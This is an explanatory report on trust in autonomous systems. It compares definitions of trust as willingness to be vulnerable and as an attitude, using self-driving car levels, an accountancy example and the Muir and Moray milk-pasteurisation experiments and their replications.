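# Trust in Autonomous Systems: Trust as Willingness to Be Vulnerable, and the Engineering Aim of Total Trust

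## What is being asked when someone asks whether to trust an autonomous system?

Research on trust in autonomous systems studies when people let machines act without watching them, and when they are right to do so. It draws on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics, safety engineering and philosophy, and covers systems such as aircraft autopilots, process plants, robots and cars. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on what trust means, whether between people or between people and robots. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found trust defined as an attitude, an intention and a behaviour.

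The question is unclear partly because people use "trust" to mean several things. An ordinary case is enough to distinguish them. A woman is driving home on a motorway in a car that steers itself, keeps its speed and holds its distance from the car in front. Her phone buzzes on the seat beside her, and she has to decide whether to look away from the road, and for how long.

### Who is watching the road

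What she may do depends on the kind of system she has. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sorts cars into levels from 0 to 5 in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver stays fully responsible ("you drive, you monitor"). At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but the driver must be available to take over when it can no longer continue. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car needs none on any road. Almost every assisted-driving system on the market in early 2026 was Level 2, including the one Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). So the woman on the motorway very probably has a Level 2 car, and the official answer to her question is no.

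Engineers call her position supervisory control. The machine acts by itself over short stretches and in restricted conditions, while a person watches it and steps in when needed. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, who helped develop the idea, lists six functions of the supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. On the motorway this means choosing the route, setting the speed, watching the road, working out why the car is drifting towards an exit lane, taking the wheel, and remembering that junction next time. If she looks away, she gives up monitoring, diagnosis and intervention, because she cannot diagnose or correct a problem she has not noticed. In a Level 3 design, the machine does the monitoring and she must respond when it alerts her.

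A driver cannot change a car's level of automation by behaving differently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the levels, defines each party's role by how the system was designed, regardless of what that party actually does. In its example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 2 car still needs supervision while its driver reads her messages, but nobody is supervising it.

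### Automation and autonomy

The car in the example steers itself, but it is fair to ask whether it is autonomous. Lewis and colleagues distinguish automation, which carries out specific actions that its designers programmed in advance, from autonomous systems, which have some degree of self-governance and can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. In UNSW Canberra's *Autonomous vehicles*, the philosopher Max Cappuccio argues that nobody feels a need to trust a washing machine. It only has to be reliable, because it makes no decisions and doesn't navigate complicated surroundings. In his view, trust became a central concept in computer science only when engineers set out to build machines that adapt to their surroundings with less and less human control.

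The self-steering car is hard to classify as either automated or autonomous. It does a set task under a person's supervision, which makes it automation, but it does that task on public roads, where no designer can list everything it will encounter. SAE International avoids the problem in its standard, which deprecates the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving" and uses "driving automation" at every level.

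The difference still matters to the driver because it affects what she can know beforehand. A few weeks of use will show her nearly everything a washing machine will do. But after a thousand uneventful miles in her car, she knows a good deal about how it handles ordinary driving and much less about how it will handle her first closed carriageway full of cones and flares at night. An autonomous system, in the usual sense, chooses its own actions with little or no supervision, in conditions its designers did not all foresee. Her car already meets such conditions, and when she looks away she also removes the supervision, so she is treating an automated car as if it were autonomous.

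### Four things that go by the name of trust

The first question is about the driver's state of mind. The most widely used definition of trust, from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation about how that party will act. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense unless an author defines it differently.

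*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the best-known review of trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is slightly different from defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The review uses a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver believes that her car has held its lane since the last town, and she feels comfortable about it continuing to do so. She forms the intention to read a message, and then she looks down. For Lee and See, trust is the comfortable feeling, while a willingness to be vulnerable is closer to the intention. Both are states of mind that a passenger in the next seat cannot see.

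The passenger can see the driver look down. This is reliance, the behaviour of letting the system do the task, and it ranges from a one-second glance to a typed reply to sleep. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, since workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching a system on also affect it. A driver may therefore trust the steering entirely but leave it off because the trip takes two minutes. Another may have no faith in it but use it anyway because she has been awake since four in the morning. Lewis and colleagues describe operators whose employer or regulator required them to use automation they did not trust, and who then found creative ways to disable it. A camera in the cabin records reliance, but we need an argument to infer from it what the driver was willing to accept.

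The car's trustworthiness is whatever about it makes trust in it deserved, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for government, calls this the system's "real competency", which exists whether or not anyone can accurately observe or measure it. The paper also ties trustworthiness to how much authority the system has and what its actions could lead to. The same car, running the same software, can be trustworthy for steering while an alert driver watches but not while she reads, so whether it is trustworthy can't be answered without specifying what it will do and who will be watching. The paper compares this to twin-engined airliners, which airlines are permitted to fly farther from the nearest diversion airport as confidence in the engines' reliability grows.

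The last of these is vulnerability, the driver's exposure to harm. If the steering fails while she is looking at the phone, she may be hurt, whether she is nervous or calm. Her trust is her willingness to accept that exposure. How exposed she is depends on the speed, the traffic and how quickly she could take the wheel again.

People other than the user can share the vulnerability without having accepted it. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) adds that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on, so we can't yet draw conclusions about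 the software from the crash. But the officers were vulnerable to whatever was controlling the car, and nobody had asked them whether they were willing to be.

Even people who know the subject well confuse these things. Sheridan writes that trusting a machine means having "reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness, and user dependence". Reliability and robustness are properties of the machine, familiarity is a property of the user, and dependence looks more like reliance than trust. The list is sensible as a set of things that bear on trust, but a designer who took it as a definition could not tell whether to improve the machine or the user's familiarity with it.

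Once the four are separated, the driver's question becomes two questions. "Do I trust this car?" is about her, and she can answer it fairly well by noticing whether her foot is hovering over the brake. "Should I?" is about what the car can do unsupervised, and who gets hurt if she misjudges that. A smooth ride and a confident advertisement may well change her answer to the first question without changing the true answer to the second. Researchers on the subject mostly say they care about the second. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on how explanations of an AI system's output affect its users, describes the key objective of work on people and automation as appropriate reliance rather than trust itself.

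### Too much and too little

Overtrust is trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less than that. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", and they call trust that matches a system's capability well calibrated. Overtrust and undertrust are states of mind. The corresponding behaviours are misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped.

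The driver overtrusts her Level 2 car if she types out a long reply because the car has never yet made a mistake with her in it. An NBC investigation found at least 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted with the system on, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 cases in which California drivers were fined for this kind of use. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the findings in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). The videos don't show how common the behaviour is, since they include only cases that somebody filmed and posted. Some of the sleeping drivers may also have nodded off because they were tired, as people do in ordinary cars, and not because they trusted the system too much.

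Better evidence comes from drivers who deliberately prepared to evade the cabin camera. Some wore sunglasses so that it could not follow their eyes, and others blocked it with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. One Californian owner who admitted to sleeping at the wheel said he did so because the system had got better. He may well be right, but a system can improve a great deal and still need somebody watching it, as this one does according to Tesla's own manual. His trust followed a real change in the car but went beyond what the car could support.

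As an example of undertrust, suppose a car once brakes hard for a shadow, and the driver switches the system off for good and steers by hand for the next three hours, though she is tired. This counts as undertrust only because she and the car together would do better on that road than she does alone. Lee and See give an example from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit the controllers could have brought. Keeping a close eye on a Level 2 car is not a sign of undertrust, because the design requires it.

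### Total trust

The driver might instead want a car that she never has to watch. Total trust is the aim that people can hand a task to a system and stop checking it. The phrase has two senses, which are easy to confuse because a driver looking at her phone is consistent with either.

Someone who asks whether to trust an autonomous system may be asking whether it deserves to be left unchecked. General Motors plans to sell a car in 2028 with technology that one of its executives, Tyson Becker, calls "so safe that it allows you to take your eyes off the road" (Associated Press, *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'*, 2026). This is a claim about the car, so evidence about the car could confirm or refute it. Such evidence may be hard to get. *Autonomics* (2019), a proposal for an engineering foundation for autonomous systems, found few theories or tools for building confidence in a system's "totally-unsupervised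 decision making" when it meets unpredictable conditions.

In the other sense, trust means that people feel able to leave the system unchecked. The Californian who slept at the wheel had total trust of this kind. That is a fact about him, and it would be just as true if his car had been much better or worse.

A system can be trusted in one sense without being trusted in the other. A manufacturer could build a car that needs no watching and find that its buyers still watch it. It could also use a smooth ride and a reassuring name to get drivers to stop watching a car that needs it. Anyone who reports progress towards "trusted" systems should therefore say which sense they mean, since a survey can measure drivers' confidence, but measuring the car's reliability requires a record of its failures.

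Total trust also needs a stated limit. It means that nobody is checking the system under certain conditions, which need not cover everywhere it could be used. A Level 3 driver may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over when the car reaches its limits. Some executives and industry experts told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, that passing control back and forth like this is unworkable or unsafe. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have brought Level 3 to the United States by then, had recently halted its programme because low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic boundaries had held down demand. The person inside a Level 4 car has nothing to do, but only within the car's service area.

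A car that the driver must supervise saves her some effort but very little time. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told the Associated Press that consumers become more willing to pay once a car lets them take their eyes off the road, because only then do they get some of their time back.

"Total trust" is a label for a tendency, and no school of engineers calls itself by that name. A carmaker's plan for 2028 does not show that engineers in general have tried to build machines that nobody needs to check. Later sections examine the evidence for whether engineers had that aim, and in which of the two senses.

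## Where does the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable come from?

The definition comes from research on how people work together in companies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) set out to explain why one person at work trusts another. The question had practical importance because a recent survey had found that 27 percent of American companies were introducing self-directed teams in some part of the business. A manager cannot easily watch such a team, so Mayer and his colleagues argued that trust has to take the place of supervision.

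They also thought that earlier researchers had confused trust with its causes and results. Suppose a survey asks employees whether their boss is competent, whether they trust her, and whether they would admit a mistake to her, and then adds up the answers. You can't tell from the total whether competence leads to trust, or whether trust leads to honesty, because it combines all three. Most of the 1995 paper is an attempt to separate trust from its causes and results.

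### What each part of the definition rules out

Mayer and colleagues define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". Under their definition, the trustor expects the other party to perform a particular action that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party.

Because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, cooperation does not prove it. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. He appears to trust the colleague because he sees little risk in cooperating.

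Being vulnerable means having something important to lose, so predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring her bad news, her employees can predict her reaction, so they don't bring her any. The paper also borrows a distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who leave home every morning without a weapon, and never consider taking one, are confident. People trust only if they recognize that others might let them down and go ahead anyway. By this standard, a driver who has never considered that her car's steering might fail does not trust the steering, even if she feels relaxed.

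In Mayer and colleagues' definition, "another party" means an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting and reacting with volition. This excludes the weather, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not make himself vulnerable to another party. The definition leaves open whether a machine could qualify.

Under this definition, trust concerns a particular action, so a general good opinion of someone doesn't count. According to the paper, the question "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "to do what?" The action must also matter to the trustor, because otherwise she would lose nothing if it weren't done. The clause about monitoring excludes a willingness that lasts only while the trustor can step in.

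### How the model works

Suppose Helen owns a small accountancy firm and is deciding whether to hand an important client to her colleague Martin. The model starts with three of her beliefs about him.

- **Ability** is his skill in the relevant area. He may be excellent at tax returns and hopeless at negotiating with a bank.
- **Benevolence** is how far he wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself.
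- **Integrity** is his adherence to principles that she finds acceptable. A man who sticks faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost has no integrity in her eyes, unless she accepts that principle too.

Mayer and colleagues chose these three headings after tabulating the causes of trust in 23 earlier works, one of which listed ten. They argue that the longer lists fit under the three headings. Loyalty, for example, falls under benevolence, and keeping promises falls under integrity. This is a reasonable way to organize the earlier work, but it does not test whether the headings are right. The paper offers six propositions for others to test and reports no new data.

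All three are Helen's perceptions. The paper calls them factors of "trustworthiness", but uses that word for how trustworthy the trustor thinks someone is, so a convincing fraud could score highly on all three.

Her general propensity to trust also matters. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a stable trait that differs between people and has the most influence before she knows much about Martin. It can also affect how she interprets mixed evidence. They give the example of a manager of doubtful integrity who has been consistently generous to one employee. That employee might reasonably rely on the generosity, or might wonder when the manager will cheat him too. Mayer and colleagues do not say how low any one factor can fall before trust fails, and they leave the question to later research.

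Helen then compares her trust in Martin with the perceived risk of the situation. Perceived risk covers the possible gains and losses, leaving aside her opinion of Martin. It depends, for example, on how much of the firm's income comes from this client. She hands over the client if her trust exceeds the perceived risk and keeps it if the risk is greater. The paper calls the handover "risk taking in relationship".

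Suppose her trust is 6 out of 10 and the perceived risk is 4, so Martin gets the client. These numbers are invented, and the paper gives no common unit for trust and risk, which makes the rule hard to test. But the numbers let us change one thing at a time from the same starting point.

If the client gets into a dispute with its bank and Martin has never handled one, Helen will see him as less able to do this job. Her trust might fall to 3, and she would keep the client herself, though she would still give him any tax return in the office. If his skills are fine but he has resented her since she refused him a partnership, the problem is his benevolence. If a former employer tells her that he padded his invoices, the problem is his integrity. The paper predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because Helen can learn about it from other people, whereas she needs time with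 Martin to find out whether he wishes her well.

If Martin stayed the same but a more suspicious owner with exactly the same information replaced Helen, the new owner's trust might also be 3, because her propensity to trust is lower.

In the final case, Helen and Martin are as they were, but the client supplies half of the firm's income instead of a tenth. Perceived risk rises to 7, and Helen keeps the client, though she thinks no worse of Martin than before. Somebody who saw only her decision might wrongly conclude that she had stopped trusting him.

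This example also shows why trust itself carries no risk. Helen can be willing for years to let Martin handle her best client, but she takes no risk as long as she handles the client herself. She becomes vulnerable when she hands the client over. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is the willingness to assume risk, from trusting behaviour, which is actually assuming it.

Helen will think better of Martin if the client is delighted, and worse of him if he embarrasses her. Some earlier researchers proposed that such outcomes change trust directly. In this model, they change it by changing her view of his ability, benevolence and integrity, so it matters how she explains the result. If Martin lost the client through carelessness, she would think less of his ability, while if he stole the client, she would think less of his integrity.

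Because of this loop, unfounded distrust can last. If Helen never hands over a client, she never gets this kind of evidence, which could correct her low opinion. The paper accepts that people may have to make themselves vulnerable before they have good grounds, in something close to blind faith, to see how the other person treats them.

### Deutsch, Gambetta and Rousseau

Mayer and colleagues (1995) credit the idea that trust requires something at stake to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who studied trust in the 1950s using experimental games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes Deutsch's 1958 definition, under which a person trusts that something will happen if he expects it and acts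 on the expectation, while believing that he would lose more by being wrong than he would gain by being right.

Deutsch's definition counts an act as trust only if the possible loss exceeds the possible gain. Suppose that handing over the client would free £20,000 worth of Helen's time, and that losing the client would cost her £100,000. Handing over the client is then an act of trust. If the freed time were worth £150,000, it would not be, even though Martin could do her the same damage. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary, and it is hard to see what it adds. They keep Deutsch's idea of vulnerability but drop the restriction, which is also absent from the 1995 definition.

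In 1988, the social scientist Diego Gambetta defined trust in terms of probability. In his account, we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to do something beneficial, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with him. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes the same approach in economics, where trust refers to calculating subjective probabilities about what others will do.

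Let *p* be the probability that Martin does the job well, *G* the gain if he does and *L* the loss if he does not. If Helen cares only about the average result, she should hand over the client when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of £20,000 and a loss of £100,000, she needs to be more than 83 percent sure of him. With a gain of £150,000 and the same loss, she needs to be more than 40 percent sure. Mayer and colleagues say their definition parallels Gambetta's, with vulnerability as the critical addition.

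Three years later, *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau et al., 1998), a review in the same journal, tried to find what different disciplines' views of trust had in common. It defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour, and took risk and interdependence to be the conditions under which trust arises. According to *What is trust*, reading notes posted online in 2011, the review also held that trust is neither a behaviour nor a choice, though it can cause or result from either.

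This definition is close to the 1995 one and also treats trust as a state of mind. But it combines willingness with positive expectations, which other researchers had offered as rival definitions, so people who disagree about what trust is can cite it. Unlike the 1995 definition, it doesn't tie the expectation to a particular action or mention monitoring.

### Does willingness add anything to expectation?

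An economist might accept the story about Helen but see no need for the word "trust", because we can work out what she will do from how likely she thinks Martin is to succeed and what she stands to gain or lose. Oliver Williamson argued this about commerce in general. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him as saying that "reference to trust adds nothing" to describing a decision to accept a risk.

They concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability, but reply that a single number leaves out the reasons behind it. Helen might put Martin's chances at 80 percent because he is careless, or because he dislikes her. A checklist could help with the carelessness but not the dislike. They also borrow Williamson's example of a girl at risk of assault, and give her an anxious father whose son knows the boy walking her home. The father asks what the boy is like rather than how probable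 an assault is.

This is a good argument against reducing trust to a number, but it doesn't show that willingness is more than expectation. Williamson's side could accept that Helen's expectation rests on detailed beliefs about Martin and still say that trust is only this well-informed expectation. The example of the boss who shoots the messenger doesn't show it either. It shows that predictability is not trust, but Gambetta was talking about the probability of *beneficial* behaviour, and the boss's behaviour is not beneficial.

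A better defence holds the expectation fixed. Two owners agree that Martin has a nine in ten chance of keeping the client, and they face the same gains and losses, but only one hands the client over. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for this with a personal threshold for accepting risk. An economist will call the difference risk aversion. But suppose the reluctant owner would accept the same odds and stakes on an investment that didn't depend on a colleague. Then her refusal must come from something about being exposed to another person, not from a general dislike of risk. If she refused the investment too, Williamson's vocabulary would be enough to explain her choice.

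The 1995 model does not make this defence as well as it could. A special readiness to depend on people would most naturally belong in the propensity to trust, which Mayer and colleagues distinguish from a person's tendency to take risks. Yet they also say that this propensity leads to a generalised expectation about how trustworthy others are. The scale they discuss for measuring it, by the psychologist Julian Rotter, includes items about what people expect, such as whether parents usually keep their promises. The distinction between willingness and expectation makes sense, but the paper does not show how often people have one without the other.

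### Is someone who checks trusting less?

In the 1995 definition, the willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. This phrase covers whether the trustor *could* check, but not whether she does. Suppose Helen hands over the client to Martin and then rings the client every Friday to ask how things are going. It isn't obvious that she trusts Martin less than an owner who never rings would.

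She is certainly taking less risk. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as an example of a lack of risk-taking, and say researchers who measure risk-taking should score it in reverse. With a Friday call, a mistake the client has noticed can continue for a week at most.

But a person can take less risk without trusting less. In the earlier case, where the client supplies half of the firm's income, perceived risk is 7 and Helen's trust is 6, so she keeps the client. If her calls bring the risk down to 5, she can hand the client over to Martin. Her trust in him is still 6, and checking lets her act on it. Another owner might make the same calls because her trust has fallen to 3, and the phone records would look identical. The paper cites earlier work in which low trust does lead to more surveillance.

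Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that philosophers often tie trust to not monitoring, arguing that someone we monitor can disappoint us but cannot betray us. They contrast this view with the 1995 model, which they read as separating trust from monitoring.

The philosophers' reasoning works best when the monitoring is complete. If Helen sat in on every meeting and approved every letter, Martin would have little opportunity to betray her. Mayer and colleagues would largely agree, since they say that people can cooperate without trust when vulnerability is minimal or absent. But with only a weekly call on Fridays, Martin has the time between calls to copy the client's files and approach a competitor, and Helen is vulnerable to him throughout.

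Checking can also affect how trust develops. Under strict controls, Helen may attribute Martin's good conduct to the controls and learn little about his integrity. Martin may take the calls as a sign of distrust. The paper quotes the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who suggested that a closely watched employee might double-cross the supervisor when he gets the chance, and that a supervisor who expects this will keep watching. The watching would then help give each of them grounds to distrust the other.

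So the definition does not support measuring trust by how little people check. Total trust requires people to stop checking as well as to be willing to be vulnerable, and they may stop only because it never occurred to them that anything could go wrong. To judge Helen's trust from her calls, we would need to know what she would do if the client stopped answering. If she would leave the account with Martin, her willingness to be vulnerable to him never depended on the calls. If she would take it back that afternoon, she was willing to be vulnerable to him for only a week at a time.

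## How was a definition made for people applied to machines, and do studies measure it?

Researchers were applying ideas about trust to machines before Mayer and colleagues published their definition in 1995. Lee and See trace this work to Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with automation, as it shapes how they deal with each other. The psychologist Bonnie Muir turned this into a theory in papers from 1987 and 1994. She drew on a sociologist's account of trust in society and on a study of trust in close relationships, both of which treated trust as a kind of expectation. So the theory behind the best-known early experiments did not define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable.

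### Muir's theory

The sociologist Bernard Barber held that trust involves three kinds of expectation, which he called persistence, competence and fiduciary responsibility. Before an operation, for instance, a patient expects that the human body will go on working as it always has, that the surgeon is technically competent, and that the surgeon will put the patient's interests before her own where duty requires it.

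The study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust as growing from predictability to dependability and then to faith. A woman might first notice that her new partner always rings when he has promised to. Later she comes to see him as dependable, and eventually she has faith that he would look after her if she fell ill, although she has not yet needed him to.

Muir combined the two accounts in a table of what a person might expect of a machine. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) sets out the table in full. For example, a machine's competence could mean that it behaves predictably now, has a dependable nature, or will remain dependable. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order as trust in a partner, from predictability to dependability to faith.

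Some of these ideas changed a good deal when researchers turned them into questions about a pump. In the questionnaire that Jieun Lee adapted from Muir's work, "responsibility" means that the pump does the task it was designed to do and maintains the volume of milk in the system, whereas Barber meant a duty to put other people first. "Faith" means that the pump will cope with other conditions in the future, whereas faith in a partner concerned the partner's motives. Rempel and colleagues also included a willingness to take risks for the sake of the relationship, which no question covers. The questions are sensible for a pump, but they are about how well it will work.

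### The milk plant

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested the theory in two experiments with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee, who rebuilt the simulation and repeated the work about three decades later, reports that the original operators were six male engineering students who could earn a bonus.

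In her version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump and a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator sets the heater by hand but can either type in the pump's flow rates or leave the pump on automatic. The score is the share of milk that is properly pasteurised.

The experimenters then introduced faults. The pump could respond exactly as requested, with a constant error or with a random one, and the display of its flow rate could be accurate, constantly wrong or randomly wrong, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's simulation, a constant error meant a rate 10 percent too high, and the pump's random error had a standard deviation of 2 percent of the requested rate.

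After each run, her operators rated their overall trust in the pump, as well as its competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and other qualities. They marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high".

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. An operator who noticed an error in the pump's display might therefore trust the pump's control less, but trust the rest of the plant as much as before.

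The students' trust appeared to start with faith, move to dependability and end with predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. Later researchers have cited this result widely, but it shows less than it seems to. The analysis took all the operators' ratings at one point, such as the first training session, and looked for the rating that best predicted overall trust. Faith coming first therefore means that operators who rated faith highly at that point also tended to rate trust highly, not that anyone observed one operator's trust pass through three stages. Six people are also very few for ranking three closely related ratings.

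Jieun Lee found a different order. She first tested 12 male students in Japan and left out three who had let their plants crash. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point, and alone accounted for 86 to 92 percent of the variation. She then tested 12 engineering students, half of them women, and dependability was again the best predictor except at the end of training, when faith was. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, a 2022 article on two such experiments, also reports that dependability was the best predictor at first, and that predictability and faith mattered later.

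Dependability may have done so well because of how the question was worded: "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" Many people would take that as another way of asking whether they trust the pump. If so, the replications mainly show that operators gave similar answers to similar questions, and we still don't know in what order trust in a machine develops.

### Did trust predict use?

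The link between trust and use matters more in practice than the order. Muir and Moray report a high positive correlation between the two. They found that operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't, and that operators monitored it less as their trust increased.

In Jieun Lee's first replication, the correlation between trust and time spent in automatic mode was only 0.31. In the second it was 0.09, which she could not distinguish from zero. Even the 0.31 is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the test treats 324 ratings from nine people as independent. Three of her operators ran the pump only by hand and three others used only the automatic mode, so their trust in the pump could have changed without any change in how they used it.

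A separate set of experiments on the same kind of plant explains part of the gap between trust and use. Lee and Moray (1992) found that trust fell when a fault appeared and then partly recovered, even while the fault continued. John Lee, later of Lee and See, wrote his doctoral thesis under Moray. The thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), reports four experiments in which operators also rated their confidence in running the plant by hand. An operator who only partly trusts an automatic pump may still use it if she thinks she would do worse by hand.

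John Lee fitted a time-series model, which uses earlier values in a series to help predict later ones. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The model fit much better than trust alone did in the later replications. Some of that fit may reflect habit, since an operator who used a controller on the last trial will often use it on the next. The individual biases also matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so part of what predicted use did not depend on how the particular controller behaved.

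*The dynamics of trust*, a report of two process-control experiments, compared trust in automation with trust in human partners doing the same job. In the first experiment, the relationship between trust and handing over tasks had the same form in both cases, but it was weaker when the partner was human. This gives some support to Muir's approach of applying a theory about people to machines. It does not show that people mean the same thing by trust in both cases, because a person can have good reasons to delegate to a colleague, such as politeness or fairness, that don't apply to a machine.

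### Why Lee and See called trust an attitude

When Lee and See wrote their review in 2004, researchers were using several definitions of trust. Lee and See called the 1995 definition the most widely used and accepted, and counted 203 citations of the 1995 paper by April 2003. They agreed that vulnerability was critical to trust but did not adopt the definition.

Their own definition places trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and her intention to rely on it. Willingness to be vulnerable is closer to the intention, so it comes after trust.

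Lee and See also make vulnerability a feature of the situation in which the trustor has her attitude, whereas for Mayer and colleagues it is what she is willing to accept. An operator could think very well of an automatic pump but refuse to hand it the last batch of the day because her bonus depends on that batch. On Lee and See's definition, she trusts the pump in a situation where she is vulnerable. On Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition, her refusal doesn't settle whether she trusts it. She may be unwilling to be vulnerable to the pump, or she may be willing in general but think this particular risk is too high.

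Lee and See define trust as an attitude because researchers who define it as an intention or a behaviour may mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for the effects of trust. This is a strong argument against treating behaviour as trust.

The argument works less well against willingness. In Lee and See's own example, an operator who has no time to switch the automation on still intends to use it, so the lack of time affects only her behaviour. They add a case in which switching the automation on takes more effort than it is worth. Here the operator probably doesn't intend to use it, but she might be willing to be vulnerable to it if somebody else switched it on. Mayer and colleagues had already separated this willingness from the act of taking a risk. Lee and See's choice to define trust as an attitude had a mainly practical benefit, because researchers can measure an attitude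 with a questionnaire without exposing anyone to harm.

### From ability, integrity and benevolence to a pump

Mayer and colleagues said that trust depends on how the trustor sees the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See match these to the three kinds of information about machines that John Lee and Moray identified in 1992.

| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What an operator might ask |
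|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does | Has the pump delivered the rates I asked for? |
| Integrity | Process: how the automation works | Does its way of controlling the flow suit this job? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why somebody developed it | Am I using it for what its designer intended? |

Ability means nearly the same thing in a machine as in a person, but integrity changes meaning. A colleague has integrity if they stick to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. In a pump, integrity means that the algorithm is suitable and the operator can understand it, and an algorithm can suit a job without involving any principles.

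The match between benevolence and purpose is the weakest. Lee and See say that purpose reflects a perception that the machine is well disposed towards its user, but they define it as how far people are using the machine as its designer intended. People can use a machine as intended without it being well disposed towards them. If a designer built a navigation system to send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, a driver who follows its directions is using it as intended, but she would be wrong to think that the system or its designer meant to serve her interests. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, likewise find that ability translates reasonably well to AI systems while benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software".

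The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Lee and See list predictability under performance when describing the three bases, but under process when classifying an earlier study. The scheme is still useful to designers because it separates three kinds of information they could give an operator. Lee and See also draw on research on trust between people, which suggests that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with one. An operator who knows only that the pump has worked so far may lose her trust at the first fault. If she also knows how it works, she may recognise the fault as minor.

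Hoff and Bashir later proposed another model after reviewing studies published between 2002 and 2013. Jieun Lee describes it as having three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture or personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, mood and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first by reputation and then from using it. Two drivers with the same new car may give different trust ratings because one likes gadgets, is tired or has read a bad review.

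Hoff and Bashir treat risk differently from Mayer and colleagues. In the example of the 1995 model, Helen, who owns an accountancy firm, kept back her most valuable client. Her trust in Martin stayed the same, but the perceived risk rose. In Hoff and Bashir's model, perceived risk helps shape situational trust, so the same decision could count as a fall in trust. Anyone comparing studies needs to know which model the researchers had in mind.

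### How the two definitions got mixed up

Later authors often combine the two definitions. Haritz and colleagues say that the most common definition of trust in AI, "following" Lee and See, is that users are willing to be vulnerable to the actions of an AI or other automated system when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See's definition doesn't mention willingness to be vulnerable. Their review quotes that phrase from Mayer and colleagues, but then rejects their approach and defines trust as an attitude. Haritz and colleagues have combined the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition with the uncertain situation in Lee and See's 2004 definition.

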